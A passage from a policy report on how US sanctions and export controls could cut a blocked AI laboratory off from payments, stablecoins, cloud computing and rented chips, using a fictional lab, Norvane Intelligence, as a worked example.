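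Prosecutors want to try Storm again on the other two charges. According to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026), the judge had set the retrial for 26 April 2027 but had not yet ruled on Storm's request for an acquittal. His lawyers have cited a recent Supreme Court decision that Cox, an internet provider, was not responsible for its customers' music piracy. That was a copyright case, whereas IEEPA expressly makes it a crime to aid and abet a violation. The argument seems more likely to help a company that knows some of its users are probably breaking the law than one that has received a letter naming those users.

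### Reporting a crime to prosecutors

A company that discovers a possible crime can report it to the Justice Department in the hope of avoiding charges. In March 2026 the department adopted its first policy on such reports to cover nearly all corporate crime, and its National Security Division, which handles sanctions and export control cases, confirmed that the policy applied to its work, according to the law firm Steptoe. Prosecutors will decline to charge a company that meets four conditions:

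- It voluntarily reported the misconduct to an appropriate criminal office of the Justice Department.
- It cooperated fully with the investigation.
- It fixed the problem promptly and properly.
- There were no aggravating circumstances, such as especially serious harm, misconduct throughout the company or a record of earlier offences.

Under the first condition, a company that reports only to OFAC may receive a smaller civil fine but still be prosecuted. The new policy is more generous than the National Security Division's 2024 version, which normally offered a non-prosecution agreement instead of a decision not to prosecute.

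Fagell and colleagues, lawyers at Covington & Burling, doubted in April that the change would make much difference. The policy does not set out how prosecutors will judge how serious an offence is, and the division could treat almost any sanctions crime as too serious because it affects national security. The division had also reached only four public resolutions in about a decade under its own policies, and in two of those the organisation was largely the victim of its employees' fraud.

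Two months later the division declined to prosecute Robert Bosch, a German engineering company. Two of Bosch's foreign subsidiaries had sold Huawei more than $70 million worth of sensors and software without the licence BIS required. The products came from outside the United States, but the export rules covered them because they were made with American technology. According to the Justice Department's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, Bosch agreed to give up $11,430,098 in profits and paid BIS a fine of about $36.2 million, part of which counted towards the profits it owed.

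This was an ordinary commercial case of the kind Fagell and colleagues had been waiting for, but it did not test the policy very hard, because Bosch maintained that its staff had misunderstood the rules, not wilfully broken them. In its letter to Bosch's lawyers, the Justice Department (2026) also said that it was giving no protection to individuals, so employees who report a breach for the company may be putting themselves or their colleagues at legal risk.

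Self-disclosure would probably not help a provider much if it had ignored an emergency notice. Officials who sent it a list of accounts to close already know about those customers, so the provider has nothing new to report unless it finds others.

Bosch's case came under ECRA, as do most prosecutions over AI chips. Chips are physical items, so export control law is the natural choice. In November 2025, for example, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with conspiring to violate ECRA by sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. ECRA's criminal clause, like IEEPA's, requires wilfulness and carries a maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If a future order used IEEPA to ban computing services, prosecutors would use IEEPA's penalties instead.

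### What prosecution adds in an emergency

Prosecution is far too slow to stop an AI system that is already running.

| Defendant | Conduct | Result | Time after the conduct ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNP Paribas | 2004 to 2012 | Guilty plea, July 2014 | About two years |
| Binance | January 2018 to May 2022 | Guilty plea, November 2023 | 18 months |
| Virgil Griffith | April 2019 | Sentence, April 2022 | Three years |
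| Tomás Niembro Concha | Bank failed in 2023 | Guilty plea, March 2026 | About three years after the failure |
| Roman Storm (sanctions charge) | 2022 | Retrial due April 2027 | About five years |

Most of these defendants pleaded guilty, and cases that go to trial can take longer. Prosecutors indicted a man named Jin in 2022 over sales of North Korean tobacco, and Australian police arrested him the following year as he tried to leave for China. His first trial, in October 2025, ended in a mistrial. At the second, in April 2026, the jury acquitted him of conspiring to commit bank fraud but reached no verdict on five sanctions-related charges. He then pleaded guilty and received a 48-month sentence, with credit for time served, according to the law firm Willkie (2026).

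The threat of prosecution can still affect what a company does on the first day. A large cloud provider could treat an OFAC fine as a cost of doing business, but an executive who decides to keep an account open after a letter has arrived risks going to prison. The threat should therefore work best on managers who live in the United States and know about the order. It will have much less influence on people who never expect to enter a country that would extradite them, and it cannot make a company find an account it does not know it has.

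Prosecutions are also rare. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, counted 10 prosecutions and 12 convictions under IEEPA's penalty section in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year. The true number of sanctions cases may be higher, because prosecutors can charge them under other laws. The Justice Department's plea agreement with BNP Paribas, for instance, used the general conspiracy statute. The low count could mean that companies mostly obey, or that prosecutors seldom catch those that do not.

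Prosecutors can move faster by asking a judge for a warrant to seize property connected with a crime, which requires probable cause but no trial. In June 2021 the Justice Department used court orders to seize 33 websites belonging to an Iranian broadcasting union, which had been using an American company's domain names without an OFAC licence. A similar warrant might let the government take control of a server or an online account before charging anyone. Investigators would first have to identify the server or account, and would probably need the provider's help.

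## How do banks and payment companies stop a forbidden payment?

Banks compare the names in a payment with OFAC's lists and hold any payment that looks like a match. This works reasonably well when an order names the party to be cut off, but badly when that party hides behind another company or when the order forbids an activity that the payment details do not reveal.

### One payment, step by step

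Suppose OFAC adds a fictional AI laboratory, Norvane Intelligence, to the SDN List. An hour later, an American business asks its bank to wire $40,000 to "Norvayne Intelligence Ltd" in Singapore.

The bank will catch this payment only if it has loaded the new list into its screening software. Some banks import the list themselves and others wait for a data supplier to do it. Any payment to Norvane that goes through in the meantime is a breach.

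The software ignores capitals, punctuation and endings such as "Ltd", then scores how similar the two names are. One common measure, the Levenshtein distance, is the number of letters you would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other. "Norvayne Intelligence" is one letter away from the listed name and has 21 characters, so it scores about 95 out of 100. According to *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), OFAC's own search tool combines this measure with one that gives more weight to the start of a name and another that compares how names sound.

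The bank sets the minimum score that raises an alert, and any threshold will produce some errors. "Krimea", the spelling that Amazon's software missed, scores 83 against "Crimea". An unrelated "Haven Bank" would score 90 against Havin Bank, which is on OFAC's lists. With a threshold of 85, the software would miss the Crimean address and stop the unrelated bank's payment.

After an alert, the payment waits while an employee compares other details, such as the payee's address and registration number, or a person's date of birth. The employee may ask the customer what the payment is for, and can pass a difficult case to a senior colleague.

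The bank releases the payment if the payee turns out to be a different company, and blocks the money if the payee is Norvane. If the order had only banned Americans from buying Norvane's services, the bank would reject the payment instead and the customer would keep the money. The bank has 10 business days to report a block or a rejection to OFAC.

### Why ownership is harder to check than names

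A payment message gives the payee's name but not its shareholders. To apply the 50 percent rule, the bank has to get ownership records elsewhere, usually from a company register or a commercial database. Some countries do not publish these records, and a company can change owners without changing its name.

Small differences in ownership can also change whether a company is blocked. Suppose a blocked person owns 50 percent of a holding company, which owns 50 percent of a laboratory. The holding company is blocked, so its whole stake counts and the laboratory is blocked too, although the person's indirect share of it is only 25 percent. If the person instead owned 49 percent of the holding company, and the holding company owned all of the laboratory, neither company would be blocked under the rule. AI start-ups may be especially hard to check, because their shareholdings change with each round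 of investment.

Exporters may soon have to do similar checks. In September 2026 the law firm Willkie advised them to review their screening because a 50 percent rule for exports might return. That rule would come under export controls, not IEEPA.

### How many alerts are false?

If a bank handles one million payments a day and its software flags 1 percent of them, it gets 10,000 alerts a day. At five minutes each, they take about 833 hours to review, or a full working day for 104 people. If ten of the flagged payments really involve a blocked party, one alert in 1,000 is correct.

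These numbers are only an illustration, and good published figures are scarce. VIPS's *AI for Sanctions and AML Screening* puts the share of false alerts above 95 percent but gives no source. If exactly 95 percent were false, 500 of the 10,000 alerts would be correct, 50 times as many as in the example, but reviewers would still spend nearly all their time on innocent customers.

Raising the threshold does not help when two companies have the same name. If OFAC listed MiniMax, one of the Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accused of distillation, banks would also get alerts for Minimax, a German company that makes fire-protection equipment. A person could quickly tell the two apart, but only after reaching the alert in the queue.

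Language models could shorten the queue. Allen and Hatfield, of the Federal Reserve Board, asked models from four families how likely pairs of names and addresses were to match. On average, the larger models produced 92 percent fewer false alarms than the best conventional method and found 11 percent more of the true matches. The table shows how a 92 percent reduction in false alarms would affect the bank in the example, and what would happen if the bank lowered its threshold instead.

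| | Alerts a day | Hours of review | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 10,000 | 833 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Lower threshold, twice the alerts, one more true match | 20,000 | 1,667 | 1 in 1,818 |
| Language model removes 92 percent of false alarms | 809 | 67 | 1 in 81 |

The last row is probably optimistic. Half of the pairs in the experiment were true matches, compared with one payment in 100,000 in the example. The experiment also covered only organisations, not people, from ten countries in Europe, North America and Australasia. Chinese company names might be harder to match because they can have several spellings in the Latin alphabet. However, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

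The main drawback was speed, as the larger models took more than 10,000 times as long as conventional software. Allen and Hatfield therefore used conventional matching for the easy cases and a language model for the uncertain ones, which cut the running time by 45 percent with no loss of accuracy.

OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) argues that false alarms cost little if a language model reviews them instead of a person. Banks could then lower the threshold for flagging a possible name match and catch more disguised names. But a bank would still be strictly liable if the model wrongly released a payment, so many will probably want a person to check at least some of its decisions.

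### Payments that settle in seconds

A bank can hold a wire transfer while someone reviews it, but the recipient of an instant payment can usually spend the money within seconds, at any hour. Even a five-minute review is therefore too slow unless the bank can take the payment out of the automatic process.

In guidance from September 2022, OFAC left each bank to decide, based on its own risks, whether and how to screen instant payments. It considered payments between accounts at American banks less risky, because both banks should already have checked their customers. Payments need more care if they are unusually large, go to or from a foreign bank, or go to a foreign recipient the customer has never paid before.

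OFAC also encouraged the designers of payment systems to let banks pull out a suspicious payment for investigation and send each other questions about it. Banks that cannot ask questions may let payments through with too little information, or stop many that have nothing to do with sanctions. OFAC did not exempt instant payments from strict liability, and it warned that speed should not discourage banks from using suitable controls.

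For domestic payments, this approach relies on banks checking their customers rather than every transfer. That could leave a gap on the first day of an emergency order. If a bank rechecks its customers overnight, a newly blocked company with an account there could send and receive instant payments until that night's check.

### How stablecoin issuers freeze tokens

A stablecoin is a digital token designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. Holders can send it to each other on a blockchain, a public ledger shared by many computers, without going through a bank. A stablecoin's issuer does not review each transfer, but it can freeze the tokens at a particular address. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, does this by adding the address to a blacklist in the token's code. The address can still receive tokens but can no longer send them.

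Stablecoin issuers can act quickly when somebody tells them which addresses to freeze. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.36 billion from the Binance exchange. According to *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (Novaknown, 2026), Tether froze 971 million of its tokens 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze 823 million of its USDC stablecoins three minutes later. *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026) puts the total frozen within an hour of the alarm at more than $2.3 billion.

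The thieves still had about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer that could freeze them. Some of the frozen wallets did not belong to the hackers, according to *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026). The case was unusually favourable for freezing funds because the victim had a strong reason to report the theft, while a company that loses a customer to a sanctions order has less reason to help.

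The target of a Tether freeze can learn of it in advance. According to BlockSec's *USDT Freeze 2026* (2026), several people at Tether have to approve a freeze, and anyone watching the blockchain can see the proposal before it takes effect. BlockSec, which sells compliance software, examined 8,310 proposals between November 2017 and February 2026. In 449 of them, the targets moved money out during the delay, about $215.5 million in total. The median time from the proposal to the first transfer out was 77 minutes, and the shortest was three seconds.

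An earlier investigation by AMLBot, another compliance company, found a 44-minute delay between the start of a freeze and its enforcement, and counted $78 million in escaped funds. Bitquery's *The Tether Freeze Regime* (2026), however, says that a single key carries out the freezes and that the code gives no warning. BlockSec's account seems more likely, since AMLBot also found a delay.

A freeze can still fail after the issuer has approved it. On Ethereum, one of the main blockchains, a freeze is an ordinary transaction, and the companies that assemble each block of transactions can put a better-paid one first. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) documents cases in which a transfer out of an address went through before a freeze that Tether or Circle had submitted earlier. At least 7.3 percent of the USDT addresses and 18.7 percent of the USDC addresses in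 the study were already empty when the freeze took effect, though some owners may have moved their money before the freeze was submitted.

Tether's record is much better when OFAC supplies the address. Bitquery found that Tether had frozen all 180 OFAC-listed addresses in its data by August 2026. Bitquery could not measure how long each freeze took, but BlockSec reports that Tether froze four Iranian-linked wallets holding $131 million within hours of their listing in July. In April, Tether froze $344 million at two addresses in coordination with American authorities, and OFAC listed the addresses afterwards. Freezing before the announcement gives the target less warning, and officials could try the same with an AI company's accounts.

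For other addresses, Bitquery found that about four in five freezes in 2026 came more than a week after the address first received money. This somewhat overstates Tether's slowness, because an address may do nothing suspicious for months. Still, later freezes caught a smaller share of the money. On Ethereum, 41 percent of the money had left addresses that Tether froze within a week, compared with 88 percent for those it froze after six months.

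Tether also seems to freeze many innocent users' addresses. By August 2026 it had released 1,303 of the 11,045 addresses it had ever frozen, after a median wait of 386 days on Ethereum and 49 days on the Tron blockchain. Bitquery treats these freezes as mistakes because only four of the 1,303 addresses had ever had a label linking them to crime. This suggests they were mistakes but doesn't prove it, because fewer than 6 percent of the addresses that are still frozen have such a label.

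### What the GENIUS Act will require

The GENIUS Act, a 2025 law on stablecoins, requires the issuers it covers to be able to block, freeze and reject forbidden transactions, and to obey lawful orders to seize, freeze or destroy tokens. In April 2026, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury office that deals with money laundering, proposed detailed rules jointly with OFAC in *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026).

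Stablecoin issuers must also maintain an effective sanctions compliance programme. WilmerHale's *Treasury Announces Proposed Rule to Implement the GENIUS Act's Requirements* (2026) quotes the Treasury as saying that this is the first time federal law has explicitly required a particular kind of company to have one. Banks and cloud providers have no equivalent statutory duty.

Regulators are issuing the rules in stages. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued its main stablecoin rule in October 2026, which takes effect with the Act on 18 January 2027. The OCC left sanctions and money laundering to a separate rule, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). In April, FinCEN and OFAC noted that nobody had yet determined which stablecoins and issuers the Act would cover.

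Stablecoin issuers will be able to freeze the coins of many people they cannot identify. According to Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026), the proposed sanctions duties cover later trades between other people as well as the issuer's own customers. But the identity checks regulators proposed in June cover only direct customers. Sanneh's *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (2026) reports that the regulators considered it unfeasible to check every holder. An issuer will therefore depend on OFAC, the police or a blockchain analyst to connect an address with a blocked laboratory.

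### How the dollar makes foreign banks comply

Foreign banks need American banks to make most dollar payments. A bank in Dubai, for example, may keep a correspondent account at a bank in New York, through which it sends and receives dollars for its customers. This lets the United States put pressure on the Dubai bank. If it sends a forbidden payment through New York, it causes a violation of American law, and American prosecutors can charge it, as they did BNP Paribas.

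The other method works even if the forbidden payment never touches the United States. Under some sanctions programmes, the Treasury can order American banks to close or restrict a foreign bank's correspondent accounts because that bank dealt with a blocked party. A December 2023 executive order, for instance, authorised this against foreign banks that help Russia's military industry. Most international banks would lose far more business by losing access to dollar payments than by dropping one customer, so they often drop the customer before the Treasury acts.

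The Treasury still uses this kind of pressure. In September 2026 Willkie reported that FinCEN and OFAC had targeted Banque Misr UAE over its continued support for Iran.

The threat is weaker against a bank that does little business in dollars, and it can stop deterring a bank once the Treasury has carried it out. In 2012 the Treasury cut off the Bank of Kunlun in China from the US financial system for dealing with Iranian banks. Kunlun went on handling Iranian business for years, since it had already lost that access. China could similarly use one expendable bank to pay for a blocked laboratory's computers, especially if the supplier was Chinese and accepted yuan.

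### What a payment reveals about AI

A bank can see who is paying whom and how much, but not which AI model the customer runs or why. A $40,000 payment to Amazon Web Services might cover a shop's website, a hospital's records or the training of a model for cyberattacks. The bank may also see a code for the payee's line of business, which is too general to help, or a note from the payer, who can write anything in it.

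Banks could therefore help enforce an order that blocked Norvane by name. They could do very little to enforce an order that banned training runs above a certain size, or one that allowed people to use a model for translation but not for hacking. A nervous bank might respond by refusing all payments to AI companies, an extreme form of over-compliance (refusing more than the order forbids).

Blocking a payment to a cloud provider does not itself shut off the customer's machines. If the provider bills monthly, the customer may have used them for weeks before the bank sees a payment. Blocking that payment leaves the bill unpaid, and the provider may give the customer more time before suspending the account. The provider could switch off the machines much sooner if the government contacted it directly.

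Payment records may be more useful for finding people than for stopping them. IEEPA lets the president demand records, so investigators who knew of a suspicious reseller could ask banks who had paid it, then send those names to cloud providers. But FinCEN recently withdrew a six-year-old proposal to make banks and other firms collect more of this information, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. The proposal would have lowered the threshold for collecting and passing on identity details for cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250, and extended the requirement to cryptocurrency.

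### Prepaid credit and resellers

A customer who buys $10,000 of prepaid AI credit makes one payment and can then use the credit for months. If OFAC blocks the customer a week later, the bank has no further payment to stop. The AI company has to freeze the remaining credit, which it can do only if it knows who holds that credit.

A settlement over gift cards suggests how OFAC might treat a company that does not check who receives its products. Between September 2016 and September 2021, the American company Tango Card sent 27,720 gift cards and promotional debit cards to people apparently in sanctioned places. The cards were worth $386,828, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2022), or about $14 each. Tango Card had screened the businesses that bought the cards but not the people who received them. An AI company that sells credit in bulk could make the same mistake if it screens only the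 buyer, and the buyer gives access codes to others.

Resellers hide users from the bank in a similar way. A reseller may collect small payments from thousands of people abroad, in yuan or cryptocurrency, and then pay an American AI company one large bill in dollars each month. The American company's bank sees only a payment from the reseller. If OFAC blocked the reseller, the bank could stop that payment, but doing so would also cut off every innocent user, and the forbidden user could move to another reseller.

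### Purchases by AI agents

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, can buy computing power or access to another model. If it uses its owner's card or bank account, the bank can still screen the owner and the seller but may not know that software made the purchase. OFAC could in principle fine an American company whose agent chose a blocked supplier, but prosecutors would struggle to prove wilfulness unless someone told the agent to do so or ignored a warning.

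AI agents could also increase the number of alerts. If they made ten million small payments a day and the software flagged 1 percent, staff would have to review 100,000 alerts a day, which would take more than 8,300 hours. A bank could reduce this work by approving each supplier once and letting later payments through, but it would have to recheck every approved supplier whenever OFAC changed its list.

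Stablecoins make the problem harder, because an agent can control a blockchain address without having a bank account. If the tokens came from another holder, the issuer might never have checked anyone's identity, even under the June 2026 proposal. The issuer could freeze the address after learning about it, but the agent could watch for a proposed freeze and move the tokens to a new address first. Software almost certainly carried out the three-second escape that BlockSec recorded, and it need not have been a sophisticated AI system.

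## Can cloud providers tell who is using their computers?

A cloud provider knows which account is using which of its machines, and it can usually switch those machines off within minutes. However, it often does not know which person or company controls the account. It can therefore easily carry out an order to cut off a particular account, but may fail to cut off a particular laboratory if the laboratory signed up under another name or rents its computers through a reseller.

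### What a provider sees

Suppose that Norvane Intelligence, the fictional laboratory that OFAC added to the SDN List, rents 1,000 AI chips from an American IaaS provider and uses another company's model through an API. The two providers would typically hold different information about Norvane.

| | IaaS provider | API provider |
|---|---|---|
| **Account** | The name, email address and billing address that the customer gave | The same |
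| **Payment** | A card, bank account or invoice | A card, an invoice or prepaid credit |
| **Network address** | Where the customer logs in from and where its machines send data | Where each request comes from |
| **Use** | The number and type of chips, hours, storage and network traffic | The model, and the number, length and timing of requests |
| **Content** | Usually nothing | The requests and replies, although some contracts limit how long the provider keeps them |

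A small customer's account details may not show who it is. In 2021 the Commerce Department asked what cloud companies collected from new customers. Commenters replied that practices varied but that providers normally required an email address and a payment method, according to BIS's later proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Large corporate customers will usually have signed a contract and dealt with a salesperson as well.

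Nationality is especially hard to establish. A network address gives a rough location, which customers can disguise by routing their traffic through another country. Even an accurate location would not distinguish a French engineer in Ohio from her American neighbour. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality when BIS ordered it to cut off foreign nationals in June 2026.

Providers also seldom know a customer's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies that are more than half owned by firms based in China and certain other countries. Applying that policy requires the same ownership records that banks struggle to get for the 50 percent rule.

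The IaaS provider can learn more from patterns of use. If Norvane keeps 1,000 chips busy for weeks, with the chips constantly exchanging data and saving large files at regular intervals, it is probably training a model. The provider can see this from its own meters without reading Norvane's data. It would find it much harder to tell whether the model is meant for translation or hacking, and some cloud machines encrypt their memory so that even the provider's engineers cannot read it.

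An API provider can better judge what a customer is doing, because it has to process every request. It can run software that looks for requests about, say, breaking into a power company's network. It sees less when another cloud company sells the model, because that company then keeps the customer's account and sometimes the customer's requests.

### How a provider cuts a customer off

Once the IaaS provider has identified Norvane's account, it can:

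1. End the jobs that are running, which stops the 1,000 chips.
2. Revoke the account's keys, the secret codes that Norvane's software uses to control its machines.
3. Suspend the account, so that nobody can log in and start new machines.
4. Lock the stored files.

The provider needs to take all of these steps, because if it only changed the password, the training run could continue without anyone logged in. Locking the files matters because they may include the partly trained model. OFAC counts intangible assets as property, so under a blocking order the provider would probably have to keep the files and prevent Norvane from downloading them. If Norvane had already copied a recent version elsewhere, it could still resume training on other machines.

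API access is simpler to stop. The provider revokes the customer's keys, and the next request fails. The customer never had a copy of the model and keeps only the replies it has already received.

These controls can shut down too much. If a hospital used a scan-reading tool that ran on Norvane's machines, the provider would switch that off as well. The provider could leave some machines running, but only if a licence allowed it.

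A reseller makes this problem worse. If Norvane were one of a reseller's 300 customers, the American provider might see only a single account with several thousand chips. It could ask the reseller to disconnect Norvane, but it would have to trust the reseller to do so. Its only other option might be to disconnect all 300 customers.

### Thousands of accounts for one customer

The distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 are the best public evidence of how well a provider can recognise a customer that is hiding its identity. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the campaigns' roughly 16 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

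The 24,000 fraudulent accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. A busy programmer could make that many in a few weeks, so a limit on unusually heavy use would have either missed much of this traffic or also caught many innocent users.

Anthropic found the laboratories by looking for connections between accounts. Some accounts shared payment methods or sent similar requests with coordinated timing. In Moonshot's case, request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. An API provider can therefore identify a customer that gave a false name, but it may first have to collect a lot of the customer's traffic. A ban may then keep the customer out for only hours.

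This evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the accusation and competes with the three laboratories. Outsiders cannot check most of it. But Anthropic's figures include only the campaigns it detected, so the true scale could be larger.

The US government has since made similar accusations. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported that month. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one of several reasons Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones.

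The officials have a point about distillation, which is common and not itself illegal, although Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms restrict using it to build competing models. But the officials' reply does not settle whether the laboratories used false accounts. That is the question that matters for enforcement, because a blocked company could use the same methods to keep its access to an American model.

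### The unfinished rule on identity checks

Banks have had to identify their customers for decades. The US government has tried since 2021 to require the same of cloud providers.

On 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, relying on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the existing emergency over foreign cyberattacks. The order required the Commerce Secretary to propose know-your-customer (KYC) rules, like those for banks, for American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers. Providers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers when they opened an account and while they kept it. They would also have to keep records of each foreign customer's name, address, payment source, contact details and IP addresses.

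The order responded to the way hackers rented computers. BIS explained that hackers could use an American provider's machines for an attack and quickly move to replacements. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not record who their customers were, which left investigators with nobody to subpoena.

The order also provided for two "special measures". The Commerce Secretary could restrict or forbid accounts for people in a foreign country where many customers misused American cloud services, or for a particular foreign person with a record of such misuse. The department could have used these measures to cut off a reseller without OFAC, but only after investigating and consulting other agencies.

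President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added a duty for cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help in cyberattacks. Providers would also have to make their foreign resellers verify customers and report such training runs.

Until the department set its own test, Biden's order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a sufficiently large cluster. A provider could estimate the number of operations from its billing records. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A customer that rented 10,000 of them for 100 days could perform at most about 8.5 × 10^25 operations, slightly under the threshold. The provider could work this out without looking at the model, but it would not know about any further training the customer did elsewhere.

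BIS published a proposed rule covering both orders on 29 January 2024, three years after the first, and accepted comments until 29 April. The proposal offered exemptions to providers whose own security programmes were good enough at deterring abuse.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training runs. The revocation did not cover Executive Order 13984, so the Commerce Department could still require identity checks. It might be able to include resellers' customers, because the order also mentions sub-lessees. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule, so American cloud providers have no general duty to find out who their customers are, though they must still avoid serving blocked ones.

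### Would identity checks be worth the trouble?

Most of the companies and groups that answered the 2021 consultation worried about cost. BIS accepted that at least some providers would have to spend more, and proposed standards that accounted for a provider's size and the risks of its products. Several commenters asked for that kind of flexibility. Others opposed any exemptions, which they thought would defeat the purpose of the order.

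The cost of checking identities matters most for small accounts. A student who rents one machine for an afternoon might pay less than it costs to check a passport. A customer renting 1,000 H100s would pay about $48,000 a day, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour. A careful check of that customer's ownership would cost very little by comparison, and there are far fewer such customers.

A rule limited to large customers would therefore be an inexpensive way to find out who is training big models on rented machines, but it would have done little to stop the distillation campaigns, in which the average account was small. To stop those, an API provider would have to check ordinary users as well.

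Privacy is a serious objection to checking every customer's identity. A provider would hold copies of millions of identity documents, which hackers could steal, and journalists and dissidents with good reasons for anonymity could no longer use the service anonymously. Commenters in 2021 also asked whether the checks would comply with European and Californian privacy law. BIS replied that it had designed the proposal to comply, because some of the information was not protected and the rest fell within exemptions.

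With the checks in place, someone who wanted 24,000 accounts would need thousands of convincing identities instead of thousands of email addresses, and would find it harder to replace them within hours. Some commenters doubted that the checks would work at all, since skilled hackers could get around them. That seems too pessimistic, but a determined government could probably still obtain enough identities, and a reseller with a genuine company registration would pass the check easily.

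Commenters also objected on commercial grounds that the special measures might drive foreign customers to providers based outside the United States. If those customers left, American officials would lose both the records and the ability to have the machines switched off.

### Why export controls did not cover rented chips

While the identity rule stalled, Congress and BIS turned to the gap in export controls that let foreign companies rent chips they could not buy. The gap dated back to an opinion that BIS issued in January 2009 and confirmed in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

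On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act* to close this gap. The bill would amend ECRA, not IEEPA. It would let the Commerce Department control a foreign person's use of an American item over a network if the Secretary determined that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. According to Baker McKenzie, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party welcomed the bill as a way to restrict adversaries' access to AI chips through the cloud.

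The bill defines remote access as access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". This definition might therefore exclude access that a provider allowed despite taking reasonable care, whereas OFAC could fine the same provider under strict liability. In criminal cases, prosecutors would still have to prove the higher level of intent that ECRA already requires.

The bill had support from both parties. The House passed it 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* page, and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a companion bill in December 2025. Neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026, when International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) described Chinese companies as worried they would soon lose access to Nvidia's most powerful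 chips.

### The November 2026 rule on data centres

BIS then acted without waiting for the Senate. On 16 November 2026 it filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Because this is an interim final rule, it took effect on 19 November, before the public could comment. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

According to BIS's press release (2026), the rule was written by the Treasury and the National Security Council and at their direction. Although OFAC is part of the Treasury, Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule rests on ECRA.

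The rule controls the chips inside the data centre, and BIS still does not treat renting out a computer as an export in every case. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips abroad needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

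"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Running at full 16-bit speed, that many would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. The new rule therefore reaches much smaller customers than Biden's reporting requirement would have.

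Suppose that Norvane has its headquarters in China and rents H100s from a data centre that knows this. The rule would apply as follows.

| What Norvane rents | Total TPP | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips in Japan, to train a language model | 15.8 million | Yes |
| 500 chips in Japan, for the same purpose | 7.9 million | No |
| 500 chips in each of two data centres that work as one system | 15.8 million | Yes |
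| 1,000 chips in Japan, to recommend products in an online shop | 15.8 million | No, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems |
| 1,000 chips in Virginia that the operator bought in the United States | 15.8 million | Apparently not, because nobody exported them |

The exemption for recommender systems could be hard to apply, because language models can run on the same machines and a customer could switch from one to the other. A data centre operator can count Norvane's chips, but may have to rely on Norvane to say what they are being used for.

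The case in Virginia shows why the choice of law still matters. The rule is about American technology in foreign data centres, so it seems to leave out a Chinese laboratory that rents chips in the United States. Either the Remote Access Security Act or an IEEPA order could cover that laboratory.

The rule also depends on what the supplier or operator knows. Under export control regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids the facts. BIS requires data centres and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on their direct and indirect ownership. In effect, it has required checks on the customers of certain foreign data centres before requiring them for ordinary American cloud accounts.

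A data centre can come under the rule after it has received its chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the licence requirement applies to a change of use even if the operator took no part in the original export. An operator that starts with Japanese customers and later rents 1,000 H100s to Norvane would then need a licence. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

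The rule applied to new customers three days after BIS filed it, but existing customers can keep using their computers for three months. Although that delay is reasonable for an orderly change in trade policy, in an emergency it would leave the most dangerous customers, those whose systems are already running, connected the longest.

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent company are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

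### Megaspeed and offshore computing

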